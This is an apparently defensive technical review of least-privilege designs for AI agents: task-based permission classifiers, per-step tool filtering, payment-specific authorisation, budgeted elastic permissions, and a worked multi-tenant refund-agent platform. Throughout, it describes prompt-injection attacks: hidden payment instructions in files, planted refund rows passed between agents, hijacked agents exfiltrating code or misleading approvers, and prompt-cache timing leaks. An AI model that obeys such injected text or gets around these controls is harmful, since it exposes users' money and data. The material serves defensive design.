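Usage logs are a poor guide to which tools a task needs, as *PRISM* (2026) shows with an operations assistant that has 47 tools. One of its regular tasks is to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. The assistant used a command-line terminal in 31% of runs, so a policy generated from its usage logs would probably include the terminal. *PRISM* instead removed tools and measured how well the assistant did without them. Without the terminal, it read copies of the logs from cloud storage and did just as well. Without the file-reading tool, its success rate fell from 93% to 5%.

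### Permissions from role, policy and task

Companies give employees one role for their whole job because nobody could issue new permissions for each task. But an agent's task usually arrives as text, which software can read before the agent starts. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tests a system that uses this text to decide which credentials the agent gets.

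The system grants a permission only if it passes three tests. Let R be the set of permissions that the user's department may ever have, and C the set that a classifier predicts the task will need. Let F be the permissions that company policy removes because they are dangerous in combination with others in the set. The agent receives

(R ∩ C) \ F.

The classifier is RoBERTa-large, a small language model that Noyan trained in about 14 minutes on one graphics processor. It assigns each of 15 permissions a confidence between 0 and 1. The required confidence rises with risk, from 0.4 for the lowest of three risk tiers to 0.6 for the middle and 0.8 for the highest.

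Noyan does not print any of the test tasks, so the following example and its confidence scores are invented. An analyst in the Data and Analytics department asks an agent to fetch today's exchange rates from a central bank's website and use them to convert last month's sales figures.

1. The department's role allows the agent to read databases, make web requests and read uploaded files, among other things.
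2. The classifier gives a confidence of 0.94 for reading databases, 0.91 for making web requests and 0.10 for reading uploaded files. The first two permissions are in the highest risk tier and pass the 0.8 threshold. Reading uploaded files fails even the lowest threshold. Suppose every other permission fails too.
3. One policy rule forbids combining database access with web requests, since an agent with both could send company data to an outside server. The rule exempts Data and Analytics because its analysts are supposed to enrich reports with outside data. The agent keeps both permissions.

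If an engineer had submitted the same task, the policy rule would have removed web access, and the agent could not have fetched the rates. If the classifier had given web requests a confidence of only 0.75, the analyst's agent would have failed too.

### What task-based scoping achieved

Noyan used 600 artificial tasks from six departments of a fictional company, 500 for training the classifier and 100 for testing. To measure the reduction in risk, he weighted each permission 3, 2 or 1 according to its tier, which gave the 15 permissions a total weight of 31. Limiting agents to their departments' roles reduced this total by 27.9% on average, and adding the classifier raised the reduction to 84.4%.

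The classifier also removed 78.3% of what the roles left over, which is a stricter test than comparing it with an agent that holds every permission. It left little excess privilege as well. On its own, it left permissions with an average weight of 4.89, of which 0.53, or about 11%, was unnecessary.

However, 23% of tasks lacked at least one permission they needed, so they would fail or require someone to step in. At a slightly looser setting, the classifier also granted at least one unneeded permission in 23% of tasks. Before the experiment, Noyan had decided that a usable system should withhold needed permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks and have a precision (the share of granted permissions that are necessary) of at least 0.90, averaged over the 15 types. No configuration met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model given six examples, withheld needed permissions in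 only 11% of tasks but granted unneeded ones in 42%.

Every task was legitimate, so the results don't include a rate of blocked attacks. The 84.4% measures how much authority an attacker could not use. An attacker who wants to steal data needs only a way to read it and a way to send it out, and the analyst's agent has both.

The permissions are also coarse, because each names an action but not a particular resource. Permission to read databases, which accounted for about a third of the remaining weighted excess, covers both a price list and the payroll. Even with a perfect classifier, the analyst's agent could read more than the sales figures unless the database had its own limits. Noyan therefore recommends splitting such permissions by the sensitivity of the data before trying to improve the classifier.

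The policy rules added nothing while the classifier was working, because the classifier never granted a forbidden combination of permissions. When Noyan tested the rules without the classifier, as a backstop, they reduced the permissions of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6% but blocked 31.1% of legitimate tasks in Data and Analytics. In the exchange-rate task, for example, an agent without the classifier gets its department's whole role, including permission to read uploaded files. A rule forbids combining that permission with web requests, so the agent loses web access even though it would never have opened an upload. Noyan suggests enforcing the rules only when an agent tries to use both permissions, but has not tested this.

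### Filtering tools at each step

It is hard to predict every permission an agent will need when its task changes as it works. In *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026), the agent proposes its next tool calls, and the system decides at each step which tools it may use. Beforehand, the system inventories the agent's tools and labels those that change something as high-risk and those that only read as low-risk.

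If the agent proposes only low-risk calls at a given step, it gets all the low-risk tools. If it proposes only high-risk calls, it gets just the tools it named. If it mixes the two, it gets only the low-risk tools and has to propose the high-risk calls again later. A language model acting as a judge must also approve each high-risk call. The judge sees a short summary of the task's progress but not the agent's reasoning, so a hijacked agent cannot use that reasoning to persuade it.

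In one example, an agent reads a file in which an attacker has hidden an instruction to send money. An unprotected agent makes the payment, but AgenTRIM withholds the payment tool, so the attack fails.

Betser and colleagues, unlike Noyan, tested attacks. They used AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 versions containing prompt injections. Attacks succeeded less often against AgenTRIM than against any of the benchmark's standard defences, and the agent completed more tasks than it did without protection. Removing either the judge or the summary made attacks more successful. The system took about 1.85 times as long as an unprotected agent and cost about twice as much.

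The filter does little to protect confidentiality. An agent that is only reading keeps all its read-only tools, even those the task doesn't require. A support agent with read access to payroll could still look up salaries, because the judge reviews only high-risk calls. Companies can label sensitive read-only tools as high-risk, but they must first identify them.

### Checking the amount and the recipient

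An ordinary permission to transfer money is dangerous even when the task requires it, because an agent asked to send Bob $100 could also send $5,000 to someone else. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PAuth, which authorises only the specific payment. Each service works out from the user's request which calls to expect, and asks before accepting any others.

Suppose a user writes: "If my Citi credit card balance is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from my Chase account." PAuth handles the request as follows:

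1. The user signs the text so that the agent can't alter it, and the agent sends it to both banks.
2. A language model at each bank translates the request into simple code. Ordinary software then extracts the part that concerns that bank, which Sharma and colleagues call a slice. If b is the Citi balance, Chase's slice allows a payment to the user's Citi card of b/4, provided that b > 1,000.
3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed message that records where the number came from.
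4. The agent asks Chase to pay $300 and attaches Citi's message. Chase verifies the signature, calculates 1,200/4 = 300 and makes the payment.

If a hijacked agent requests $301 or names another recipient, Chase asks the user to approve that specific payment. The agent cannot invent a higher balance because it cannot forge Citi's signature.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and 634 improper calls, which changed an amount or recipient, used an unrelated tool or skipped a condition. PAuth would have stopped to ask the user about every improper call. All 100 tasks ran without interruption, but only after the researchers had rewritten the vague ones. In their original wording, 29 of the tasks led to a question for the user, including one that asked the agent to update a rent payment without giving the new amount.

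These results are stronger evidence than Noyan's about what happens when an agent misbehaves, because the researchers generated the improper calls directly instead of relying on an attack to deceive a particular model. The tasks were favourable, though, and the method demands a lot of the services. Each participating service sees the whole request and needs a language model that can translate it correctly, and services that do not take part make no checks.

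### When the request itself asks for too much

All three systems treat some text as evidence of what the user wants. If that text is vague, or an attacker has influenced it, the system may grant permissions the user never meant to give.

Noyan acknowledges that the classifier "will faithfully over-grant on a poisoned description". This is a serious problem when the description comes from outside. In the attack on ServiceNow's agents, an ordinary user filed a ticket that instructed the agent to copy confidential text from another ticket. If a company used ticket text as the task description, that instruction might well lead the classifier to grant permission to read and update other tickets. The same can happen when an agent delegates work, because a hijacked agent could write a broad description for the next one. Vague requests can also cause over-granting without an attacker. "Deal with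 whatever this customer needs" could justify almost any permission in the support department's role.

AgenTRIM's judge reads a summary based partly on tool outputs, so text in an attacker's file can influence the summary, perhaps by making a payment look like the next step of the task. The benchmark used general attacks, so its results are limited evidence about an attacker who knows how the summary works.

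PAuth handles vague requests best because it asks the user when it cannot derive a value. But people will find these questions annoying, so Sharma and colleagues suggest that the agent fill in the missing details first and have the user confirm the new text. If the user asks for a report to go to the third address in a contacts file, the agent looks up the address and adds it to the request. An attacker who has changed the file can then get their own address into the text that the user signs. PAuth would enforce that request exactly, so the report would go to the attacker unless the user read the text carefully enough to notice the wrong address.

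A platform can avoid this weakness by not letting the text determine the permissions. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), a reviewer lists the permitted actions and resources for each task in advance, and the model cannot add to them. This works for a nightly invoice check, which is the same every time, but it brings back the manual work that task-based scoping was supposed to remove. Surapani and colleagues argue that a platform should consider both who delegated the authority and where the content that prompted the action came from. Instructions written in the ticket could then not justify access to other people's tickets. The platform would have to track the source of every piece of text, which is hard once a model has read several sources and written something new.

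### Approval prompts

An alternative is to ask the user before each risky action. A person can notice that a payment makes no sense, whatever the task description says, but may have to answer many questions. In the PAuth benchmark, 44 of the 100 tasks required at least three tool calls, and 26 required at least five. A user who approved each call would also have to check values calculated along the way, such as a quarter of a bank balance.

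People may stop reading permission prompts, a problem known as approval fatigue. Users approved 93% of the prompts from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, according to a figure that Anthropic published in March 2026 and that is cited in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026).

The 93% approval rate is weaker evidence of carelessness than it seems. If 10 of an agent's 1,000 requests were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve the other 990, or 99%, so users who approved 93% might even have been too strict. The overall rate doesn't show how many of the 10 harmful requests they would have caught, which is the more important measure. It does show that most prompts interrupted people for an answer that was almost always yes, which makes it hard to stay alert. Prompts would be more useful if they were rare and each one gave the user a reason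 to hesitate.

### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose elastic least privilege to reduce permission prompts. The agent starts with a few permanent permissions and borrows others for a limited time, within bounds set by its owner. Borrowing draws on a budget that refills gradually. The agent can see how much of the budget each permission uses and can return permissions early. The owner is prompted only when the budget cannot cover a request.

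The price depends on how powerful the permission is and how close it brings the agent to a forbidden combination. Reading has a power of 1 and writing a power of 3. The main forbidden combination has three parts: exposure to untrusted text, access to private data, and a way to send data out or change something. If φ is the fraction of these that the agent has had during the session, the system multiplies the price by

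s = 1 / (1 − φ).

The value of s is 1.5 with one of the three and 3 with two. With all three, it would be infinite, and the system rejects the request.

A coding agent has to fix a public project and has already read comments from strangers. Borrowing the right to read the code costs 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Adding the right to write to a public project gives the agent two of the three parts, which raises the multiplier to 3, so both rights together cost (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. Borrowing both for 20 minutes would cost 240 units. Reading for six minutes and then borrowing write access for another six would cost only 93, including a small surcharge for asking again.

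In a second example, a comment tells the agent to collect its owner's private code and publish it. The agent borrows access to eight private code repositories but does not have enough budget left for a ninth. When it tries to publish the code, the system refuses, because the agent would then have all three parts. The system still refuses if the agent gives back its access to the private code, since the agent may remember what it read. The system combines the agent's next 22 requests for private repositories into a single question for the owner, who would probably wonder why an agent summarising comments needed them.

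These examples are calculations that use prices the researchers chose for illustration. The October rerun of ToolPrivBench, by the same group and a fourth researcher, gives partial evidence about one assumption. Models did respond to visible costs, but mostly by trying cheaper tools first and then using the expensive one, which is a reason to enforce the budget and not just display it. The ban on forbidden combinations works without the agent's cooperation, but only if someone labels every tool correctly. It would also block legitimate work, such as moving private code into a public project, until the owner approved an exception.

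### Harmless permissions that combine across agents

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, objects that least privilege is assessed one identity at a time, while agents can influence each other. An agent with no access to sensitive data may be able to approve someone else's access to it, or write something that another agent reads and acts on. Each permission can therefore look harmless in a review even though the combination is dangerous. This happened on AgentCore, where access to container images revealed the identifiers of other agents' memories.

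Parisel proposes drawing a graph of this influence. An arrow runs from agent U to agent V if either U can write something that V can read or the two can communicate directly, and if their permissions also span enough of the organisation to exceed a threshold θ that the company sets. An agent's effective autonomy includes the permissions of every agent it can reach by following the arrows.

To measure the span, Parisel arranges the company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at depth 0, its divisions at depth 1, and so on. If D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains two resources, the distance between them is

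F × 2^−(2D + 1),

where F runs from 1 for ordinary data to 2 for the most sensitive. Resources in different divisions have D = 0, so their distance is between 1/2 and 1. Within one division, it is at most 2 × 1/8 = 1/4. Crossing between divisions therefore always counts for more than anything that happens inside one.

Task-based scoping only partly answers the objection. Suppose a support agent has to summarise customers' complaints in a shared table of approved refunds, and a finance agent has to pay the refunds listed there. Neither has excess privilege, since the support agent may only read complaints and write to the table, and the finance agent may only read the table and make payments. A customer then submits a complaint with a hidden instruction to list a $9,000 refund payable to a stranger's account. The support agent adds the refund to the table, and the finance agent pays it.

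Noyan's rules would miss this because they check for forbidden combinations within a single task, and here the dangerous combination is split between two. To AgenTRIM's judge, the finance agent would appear to be doing exactly its task, paying a listed refund. PAuth might accept the payment too. If the finance task says to pay each refund to the account in its row, the table's signed message proves that the amount and account came from the table, but not that the row was legitimate. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa carry an agent's history over to any helpers it starts, but concede that their system cannot follow data to an unrelated agent and list chains of delegation as an open question.

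Scoping still reduces the danger. If the support agent can write to the table only while handling a complaint, an attacker has fewer opportunities, and an agent that never needs the table cannot contribute to the fraud. But ending an agent's permission does not delete what it has already written. At OpenAI, agents used key material that earlier agents had left in a shared cache.

Parisel's graph would reveal the connection between support and finance but would not stop the payment. Its results also depend heavily on the threshold, θ. With θ at 1/2, the graph would not connect an agent that reads suppliers' invoices to one that pays them if both work only with the finance division's resources, because their distance is at most 1/4, even though this is one of the most likely places for fraud. A lower threshold would connect them, but might connect so many other agents that nobody could review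 the result. Parisel describes the graph as a way to find arrangements that need closer attention, not as evidence that data has passed between the agents.

A company that finds such a connection can often break it without removing a permission that either agent needs. If the finance agent sends refunds only to the account that made the original payment, as listed in a payment record that the support agent cannot edit, the false row can no longer cause a refund to go to a stranger. A customer might still get an undeserved refund, so the finance agent also needs to compare the amount with what the customer originally paid.

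## A platform designed for hostile tenants

A refund agent needs a careful design because it reads complaints from strangers and can pay out money. Suppose a software company offers such an agent to three online retailers: a shoe shop, a bookshop and a pharmacy. Each retailer is a tenant of the company's platform. The retailer's support staff are the agent's users, and its shoppers write the complaints. The company assumes that any shopper may try to hijack the agent and that any retailer may attack the other two. The retailers and their figures are fictional, but existing products already do much of what the design requires.

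### One refund, step by step

Dana, who works on the shoe shop's support team, opens order 4417 in the support application. A shopper paid $80 for the shoes and says they arrived damaged. Dana asks the agent to handle the complaint.

1. The platform checks the signature, issuer and expiry date of Dana's sign-in token and reads the tenant from it. None of the agent's tools has a field for the tenant, so the model cannot choose a different one.
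2. A credential service issues a credential for the shoe shop, Dana and order 4417, valid for 15 minutes. The order number comes from the page Dana has open, so nothing in the complaint can widen the task. The service sends the credential to the shoe shop's gateway and not to the agent.
3. The platform starts a new virtual machine for the session. The agent's code runs there, as does any program the model writes. The machine has no access to the metadata service, and its only network connection leads to the gateway, which also forwards requests to the language model.
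4. The agent asks to read the order. The gateway queries the database using the tenant from Dana's token, and the database returns only the shoe shop's records.
5. The agent asks to refund $80. The gateway checks that the credential covers this tool and this order, and that the shopper paid at least $80 and has not already had it back. The payment service returns the money to the original card.
6. The gateway logs the call. When the session ends, the platform destroys the machine and cancels the credential.

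The first step follows AWS's *Building multi-tenant agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, which recommends putting the tenant's ID in the signed token. The guide also has the application send tenant details to the agent in web request headers so that the agent can adapt its workflow. Those details are fine for choosing the tone of a reply, but the gateway needs to take the tenant from the token because a hijacked agent could ignore or alter them.

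The credential identifies both Dana and the agent, as in AgentCore's on-behalf-of exchange. AWS recommends this over impersonation, in which the agent would carry Dana's full identity into every connected system.

For the fourth step, Cockroach Labs' *Multi-Tenant AI Agents* (2026) describes row-level security, a rule attached to a table that the database applies to every query. The application sets the tenant at the start of each transaction, and the rule hides other tenants' rows and rejects attempts to write them. If a developer forgets to filter a query by tenant, the mistake therefore can't expose the bookshop's orders to other tenants.

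Cockroach Labs, which sells the database, writes that prompt injection cannot override this rule, but that depends on who sets the tenant. An agent that could send any database command might be able to change the tenant setting itself, so in the refund design only the gateway connects to the database. The gateway must not connect as a database administrator, because administrators also bypass the rule.

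The gateway has to be outside the model because, as Pirch and colleagues point out, security advice in an agent's instructions only guides the model, and later text can override it. AgentCore's policy feature already offers a similar check, which can allow or deny a tool call according to the user's identity and the tool's inputs. But if two sessions request the same $80 refund at the same moment, both might pass the gateway before either payment appears in the records. The payment service itself therefore has to check for an earlier refund and record the new one in a single step that nothing can interrupt.

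The session's machine also needs software packages. OpenAI's sandboxes got theirs from a shared service in which agents could leave messages. Here, the company builds the packages into the machine's image, so a session doesn't need a package service. The platform has to restrict both the network and files, according to work by Anthropic cited in the 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international report on AI safety (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). If it restricts only one, a compromised agent can use the other to escape the limits.

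The gateway is therefore the most tempting target. Each AgentCore gateway works under a single execution role, according to AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*. A gateway that served all three retailers would need a role that covered all of their data, and anyone who took over that gateway would have access to all of it, so the design gives each retailer its own gateway with its own role.

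### The intersection rule

The agent may do something only if the agent, the user, the tenant and the task all allow it. Let A, U, T and K be the sets of permissions that each of these allows. The effective permissions are

A ∩ U ∩ T ∩ K.

The table applies the rule to seven possible actions. The task allows anything that concerns order 4417.

| Action | Agent | Dana | Shoe shop | Task | Result |
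|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read order 4417 | yes | yes | yes | yes | allowed |
| Refund the shoes in order 4417 | yes | yes | yes | yes | allowed |
| Cancel order 4417 | no | yes | yes | yes | refused |
| Refund the delivery charge on order 4417 | yes | no | yes | yes | refused |
| Refund order 4417 as store credit | yes | yes | no | yes | refused |
| Refund the shoe shop's order 4418 | yes | yes | yes | no | refused |
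| Refund the bookshop's order 9001 | yes | no | no | no | refused |

Each set allows at least five of the seven actions, but only two actions are in all four sets. The rule also limits the effect of a mistake. If a developer gave the agent a wildcard, every entry in the agent's column would be "yes", but the only new permission would be to cancel order 4417. The permission sets for Dana, the shoe shop or the task would still block the other four actions.

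This protection depends on the four sets being independent. If the platform misread Dana's token and identified the tenant as the bookshop, it might look up the wrong user permissions, tenant settings and orders, which would make three of the four sets wrong in the same way.

### The same rule in AWS policies

Several kinds of AWS policy can express most of this rule. They apply only to AWS resources, so they cannot check whether a refund exceeds the price of the shoes, but they can protect the photos of damaged goods that shoppers upload. Suppose all the photos are in one storage bucket and each retailer has its own role.

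- An identity policy, attached to the role, lists what the agent may do.
- A permissions boundary sets the most that identity policies can grant to the role. Here, it limits the shoe shop's role to the shoe shop's photos, so it represents the tenant.
- A service control policy sets a limit for every role in an AWS account or a group of accounts. The company uses one to stop all of its agents from deleting photos.
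- A session policy limits one set of temporary credentials. The credential service writes one for each task. AWS recommends that such credentials last between 15 and 60 minutes.

No policy type in this list covers Dana's own permissions. AWS advises checking the user's token at the resource, and the gateway can check it too.

Let I, B, C and S be the permissions that these four policies allow, in the order listed, and D the set of explicit denials in any of them. Without any other policy, the agent gets

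(I ∩ B ∩ C ∩ S) \ D.

Let a stand for reading the photos for order 4417, b for reading those for order 4418, c for reading the bookshop's photos, and d for deleting the photos for order 4417. A careless developer has written an identity policy with a wildcard.

- I = {a, b, c, d}
- B = {a, b, d}
- C = {a, b, c}
- S = {a}

The intersection is {a}, so the agent can read only the photos it needs.

A resource policy, which is attached to the resource (here, the bucket) and specifies who may use it, can change this result. According to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*, a permission from either the identity policy or the resource policy is enough within one account, so AWS takes the union of the two. Let R be what the bucket's policy grants, and suppose R = {b}. The outcome depends on whom the policy names (AWS, 2025).

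If the bucket's policy names the role, the boundary and the session policy still apply, and the agent gets

(I ∪ R) ∩ B ∩ C ∩ S = {a}.

If it names the role's current session instead, the grant bypasses both of them, and the agent gets

((I ∩ B ∩ S) ∪ R) ∩ C = {a, b}.

The agent can now read the photos for order 4418, even though the session policy for its task doesn't include them. The service control policy is the only one of the four that still limits the new grant. The same thing can happen when a resource policy names everyone but uses a condition to narrow the grant to one role. A developer trying to fix an access error could easily write either kind of policy without realising that it bypasses the task's limits.

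An explicit denial fixes this because it overrides every grant. If any of the policies denied b, the agent would be back to {a}. AWS News' *Secure multi-tenant AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore resource-based policies* (2026) describes a fictional customer that must comply with HIPAA, the US law on health data. The customer's policy denies every request from outside its private network. If the pharmacy did the same, no broad grant added later would open the agent to other networks.

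Separate accounts help too. When a role in one account uses a resource in another, both the identity policy and the resource policy have to allow it. If each retailer's photos were in a separate account, a mistake in the bucket's policy alone would not expose them.

### A hijacked agent

Now suppose that the shopper's complaint contains hidden instructions and the agent follows them.

| What the hijacked agent tries | What stops it |
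|---|---|
| Refund $5,000 on order 4417 | The gateway compares the amount with the $80 the shopper paid |
| Refund another of the shoe shop's orders | The credential covers only order 4417 |
| Send the refund to a different card | The refund tool has no field for a recipient |
| Read the bookshop's orders | The shoe shop's gateway has no access to them |
| Get cloud credentials | The machine cannot reach the metadata service |
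| Send the order's details to a website | The machine can contact only the gateway |

The gateway must make these checks on every call. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with five other government agencies, describes a scenario in which a support agent's permissions are checked only once, at startup. An attacker later takes over a scheduling component that the agent uses. The agent keeps relying on the permission decisions made at startup, and the attacker moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

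The shopper can still get $80 for undamaged shoes, because the refund is within the limits and the gateway can't check the shoes' condition. One false claim costs the shop little, but 200 would cost it $16,000. A daily limit of $2,000 would stop the agent after 25 such refunds, though honest shoppers would then have to wait too. The shop could also require a photo or a returned parcel before the gateway allows a refund, so that the agent doesn't control the evidence.

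A hijacked agent may also try to deceive Dana. In *Agentic Security*, a January 2026 slide deck, Sotiropoulos gives the example of an assistant that calls a supplier payment safe because it has "verified" the policy requirements. A finance worker believes it and approves a fraudulent payment. If Dana has to approve large refunds, the approval screen should therefore take the price and any earlier refunds from the database, not from the agent's summary.

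Finally, hidden instructions could outlast the session if the agent could save notes for later. The refund agent has no long-term memory, so it starts fresh with each complaint. This makes it less helpful with repeat complaints, but Dana can still look up the order's history.

### A hostile customer

The bookshop has more ways to attack than a shopper does, because it controls its own users, settings and data.

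The bookshop could start with the sign-in token. Retailers often want staff to sign in through the company's own identity provider, and the bookshop controls its provider, so it could issue a token that names the shoe shop as the tenant. A signature check alone would not catch this, because the signature would be genuine. The platform has to keep its own record of which provider belongs to which retailer, and reject any token whose provider and tenant don't match.

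The bookshop could also get its agent to run hostile code. The code would be confined to a virtual machine that holds no cloud credentials and no other retailer's session. It could reach anything else only through a flaw in the virtualisation software or in the bookshop's gateway. A flaw in the virtualisation software could expose other sessions on the same physical computer, so the company could reserve separate computers for the pharmacy, whose orders reveal people's illnesses.

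The bookshop could also plant instructions in its own records. Cockroach Labs notes that row-level security does not prevent this, because the agent is allowed to read those records. The agent would follow the instructions with the bookshop's permissions, so the bookshop could harm only itself. But if the software company has its own support agent that reads tickets from all three retailers, the planted text could reach an agent with access to everyone's data, much as an ordinary ticket did in ServiceNow's case. The company's agent therefore needs the same limits, with a separate session and credential for each retailer.

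The three retailers also share a language model, which could leak information through its response times. To save work, a model server may cache the results of processing the start of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt starts the same way, so the reply begins sooner. An attacker could guess the start of another retailer's prompt, send the guess and measure the delay. Cockroach Labs cites research presented in 2025 that demonstrated this on Llama2-13B, a small open model. A separate cache for each retailer would prevent this leak, although the server would process some identical text more than once.

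None of these controls stops the bookshop from issuing false refunds to its accomplices. The refunds come from the bookshop's own money, so they are a matter for its bank and the tax authorities.

### Shared or dedicated resources

The design shares some parts of the platform among the retailers and duplicates others. AWS calls this mix a bridge, and the two extremes pool and silo. In a pool, all tenants use the same runtime, gateway, memory and databases, and the platform separates the tenants by the ID on each request. In a silo, each tenant has its own copy of everything, with its own roles.

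A pool is cheaper and easier to update, but every part of it has to handle the tenant ID correctly. If one query leaves out the tenant filter and the database does not enforce that filter itself, the shoe shop may see the pharmacy's orders. In a silo, the same mistake would show the shoe shop only its own orders. A silo can still fail if the platform sends a request to the wrong copy, so AWS has each dedicated runtime check the token too and accept only requests from its own tenant.

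The total cost of silos rises with the number of tenants. If dedicated resources for each retailer cost $300 a month, the company would pay $900 a month for three retailers, which it can probably afford, but $300,000 for a thousand, even if most of them made only a few refunds a week. AWS recommends dedicated databases for regulated industries and shared ones for services with many small or medium-sized tenants.

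A bridge suits the refund agent best. The retailers can share the platform's machine image, because each session gets a fresh copy that nobody else can change. They should not share gateways, because gateways hold the permissions. The shoe shop and the bookshop can share a database with row-level security, while the pharmacy gets its own. Cockroach Labs points out that row-level security would mostly add maintenance work in that separate database.

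### What the design costs

The checks should add little delay. If a refund takes five tool calls and the gateway adds 50 milliseconds to each, Dana waits an extra quarter of a second, much less than the time the model takes to respond. Starting a new virtual machine for every session may take longer. The company could keep a few unused machines ready, but it would have to pay for them.

Wrongly refused actions are a bigger problem. Suppose that each of the four sets mistakenly leaves out 1% of the permissions that legitimate calls need. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one set blocks a given call is

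1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9%,

and the chance that a refund with five calls runs into trouble is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18.2%.

Real mistakes would be less scattered than this. If a retailer forgets to allow refunds on sale items, every such refund fails, so someone soon notices and fixes the setting. But with four sets, it takes longer to find the one that caused the refusal, and a hurried administrator may widen all of them. An error message showing administrators which set blocked the call would help.

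The retailers' settings also need upkeep. Each new retailer needs a role, a boundary and a gateway, and AWS recommends reviewing roles every quarter for permissions that agents no longer use. The company can generate these settings from a common template, which saves work but copies any mistake to every retailer.

### Agyn, a working platform with similar parts

*Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes an open-source platform that already works much like this. Each running copy of an agent serves one user and one task. When a user sends a message, the platform creates a group of containers for that conversation and gives the agent a new cryptographic identity. After five minutes without activity, it stops the containers and deletes the identity. The agent's files remain, and the next message starts a new copy that can use them.

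Agyn keeps passwords away from the model. The agent's program runs in one container, and each tool server (a program that provides tools to the agent) runs in a separate container with its own files. The platform usually gives a password only to the tool server that needs it. A hijacked agent could still use the tool to do harm, but it couldn't read the password and send it to someone. The network also blocks every connection the agent's rules don't explicitly allow.

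Companies describe their agents in text files, including each agent's tools, passwords and resource limits. A colleague can therefore review a change to an agent's permissions before it takes effect, as programmers do with code, though someone still has to manage the permissions.

Agyn differs from the refund design in several ways. Whoever configures the computers decides whether its containers run in separate virtual machines. Agyn keeps some files between sessions, and these may preserve an attacker's instructions. Benkovich and Valkov do not describe any check on a tool's inputs, so a company would have to add the test that stops a $5,000 refund on $80 shoes. They acknowledge that Agyn does not yet enforce hard spending caps and that parts of its permission system are incomplete.

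The evidence that Agyn is secure is thin. Both authors work for the company that makes it, and their evaluation is a table comparing five platforms on seven features, in which only Agyn has all seven. The table marks AgentCore's credential isolation as "partial support or unknown status". The paper does not report any attempt to attack the platform, so it shows that these parts can work together in one product but not how well they withstand an attacker.

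### Who should do what

The software company cannot do all of this alone. The Singapore Consensus, which more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to, includes a companion report on managing the risks of agents. In it, Bengio and colleagues divide the main duties as follows:

- Agent developers limit permissions to the current task and check tool calls before they run.
- Deployers, the organisations that put agents to work, adapt those limits to their own circumstances and decide which actions need fresh authorisation.
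- Cloud platforms provide isolated environments with restricted files and networks, and credentials that work only in the intended runtime.

Whoever controls the product is responsible for enforcing the isolation. For the refund agent, that is the software company that developed it. Each retailer decides how much its staff may refund and which refunds need a supervisor's approval. The cloud provider supplies the virtual machines and has to keep them apart.

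In guidance that CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, the six government agencies ask developers to give every agent its own cryptographic identity. They say vendors and operators should issue temporary credentials for powerful actions and have a central service authorise each request. They also say that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when an action needs human approval.

OWASP (2025), a software security organisation, published a list of the ten main risks of agents, which more than 100 experts helped to write. Tool misuse is second and abuse of identity and privilege is third. The list's remedy for the third risk is to issue "short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens per task", as quoted by Descope, which sells identity software. The refund agent's 15-minute credential follows this advice.

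These sources agree on least privilege but differ on what an agent should be allowed to do by default. The government agencies are the strictest, and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that do not involve sensitive information. That advice might allow an $80 shoe refund but would rule out the pharmacy's orders. AWS is far more permissive, and the second part of its series on multi-tenant agents uses healthcare as its main example.

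They also disagree about when a person should step in. Sotiropoulos, who helps lead OWASP's work on agents, lists approval of each action among the main protections, which would require Dana to confirm every refund. Bengio and colleagues reserve approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. The agencies want an agent that is unsure to stop and ask a person, whereas AWS also allows software to grant extra permissions for a limited time. A threshold seems sensible for the refund agent, so that it makes small refunds alone and Dana reviews the large ones, which are rare enough for her to read carefully.

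The biggest gap is in the permissions a new agent starts with. AWS tells customers to start with none, although its own starter toolkit gave agents wildcard permissions. Bengio and colleagues do not include narrow default roles among the duties they assign to cloud platforms. The government agencies go further by addressing their advice on minimum privileges to vendors as well as to the organisations that run agents. By that standard, a provider that supplies a broad default role is at fault, along with any customer who keeps it. But the advice isn't binding, and Bengio and colleagues note that least privilege is not yet an enforceable regulation.
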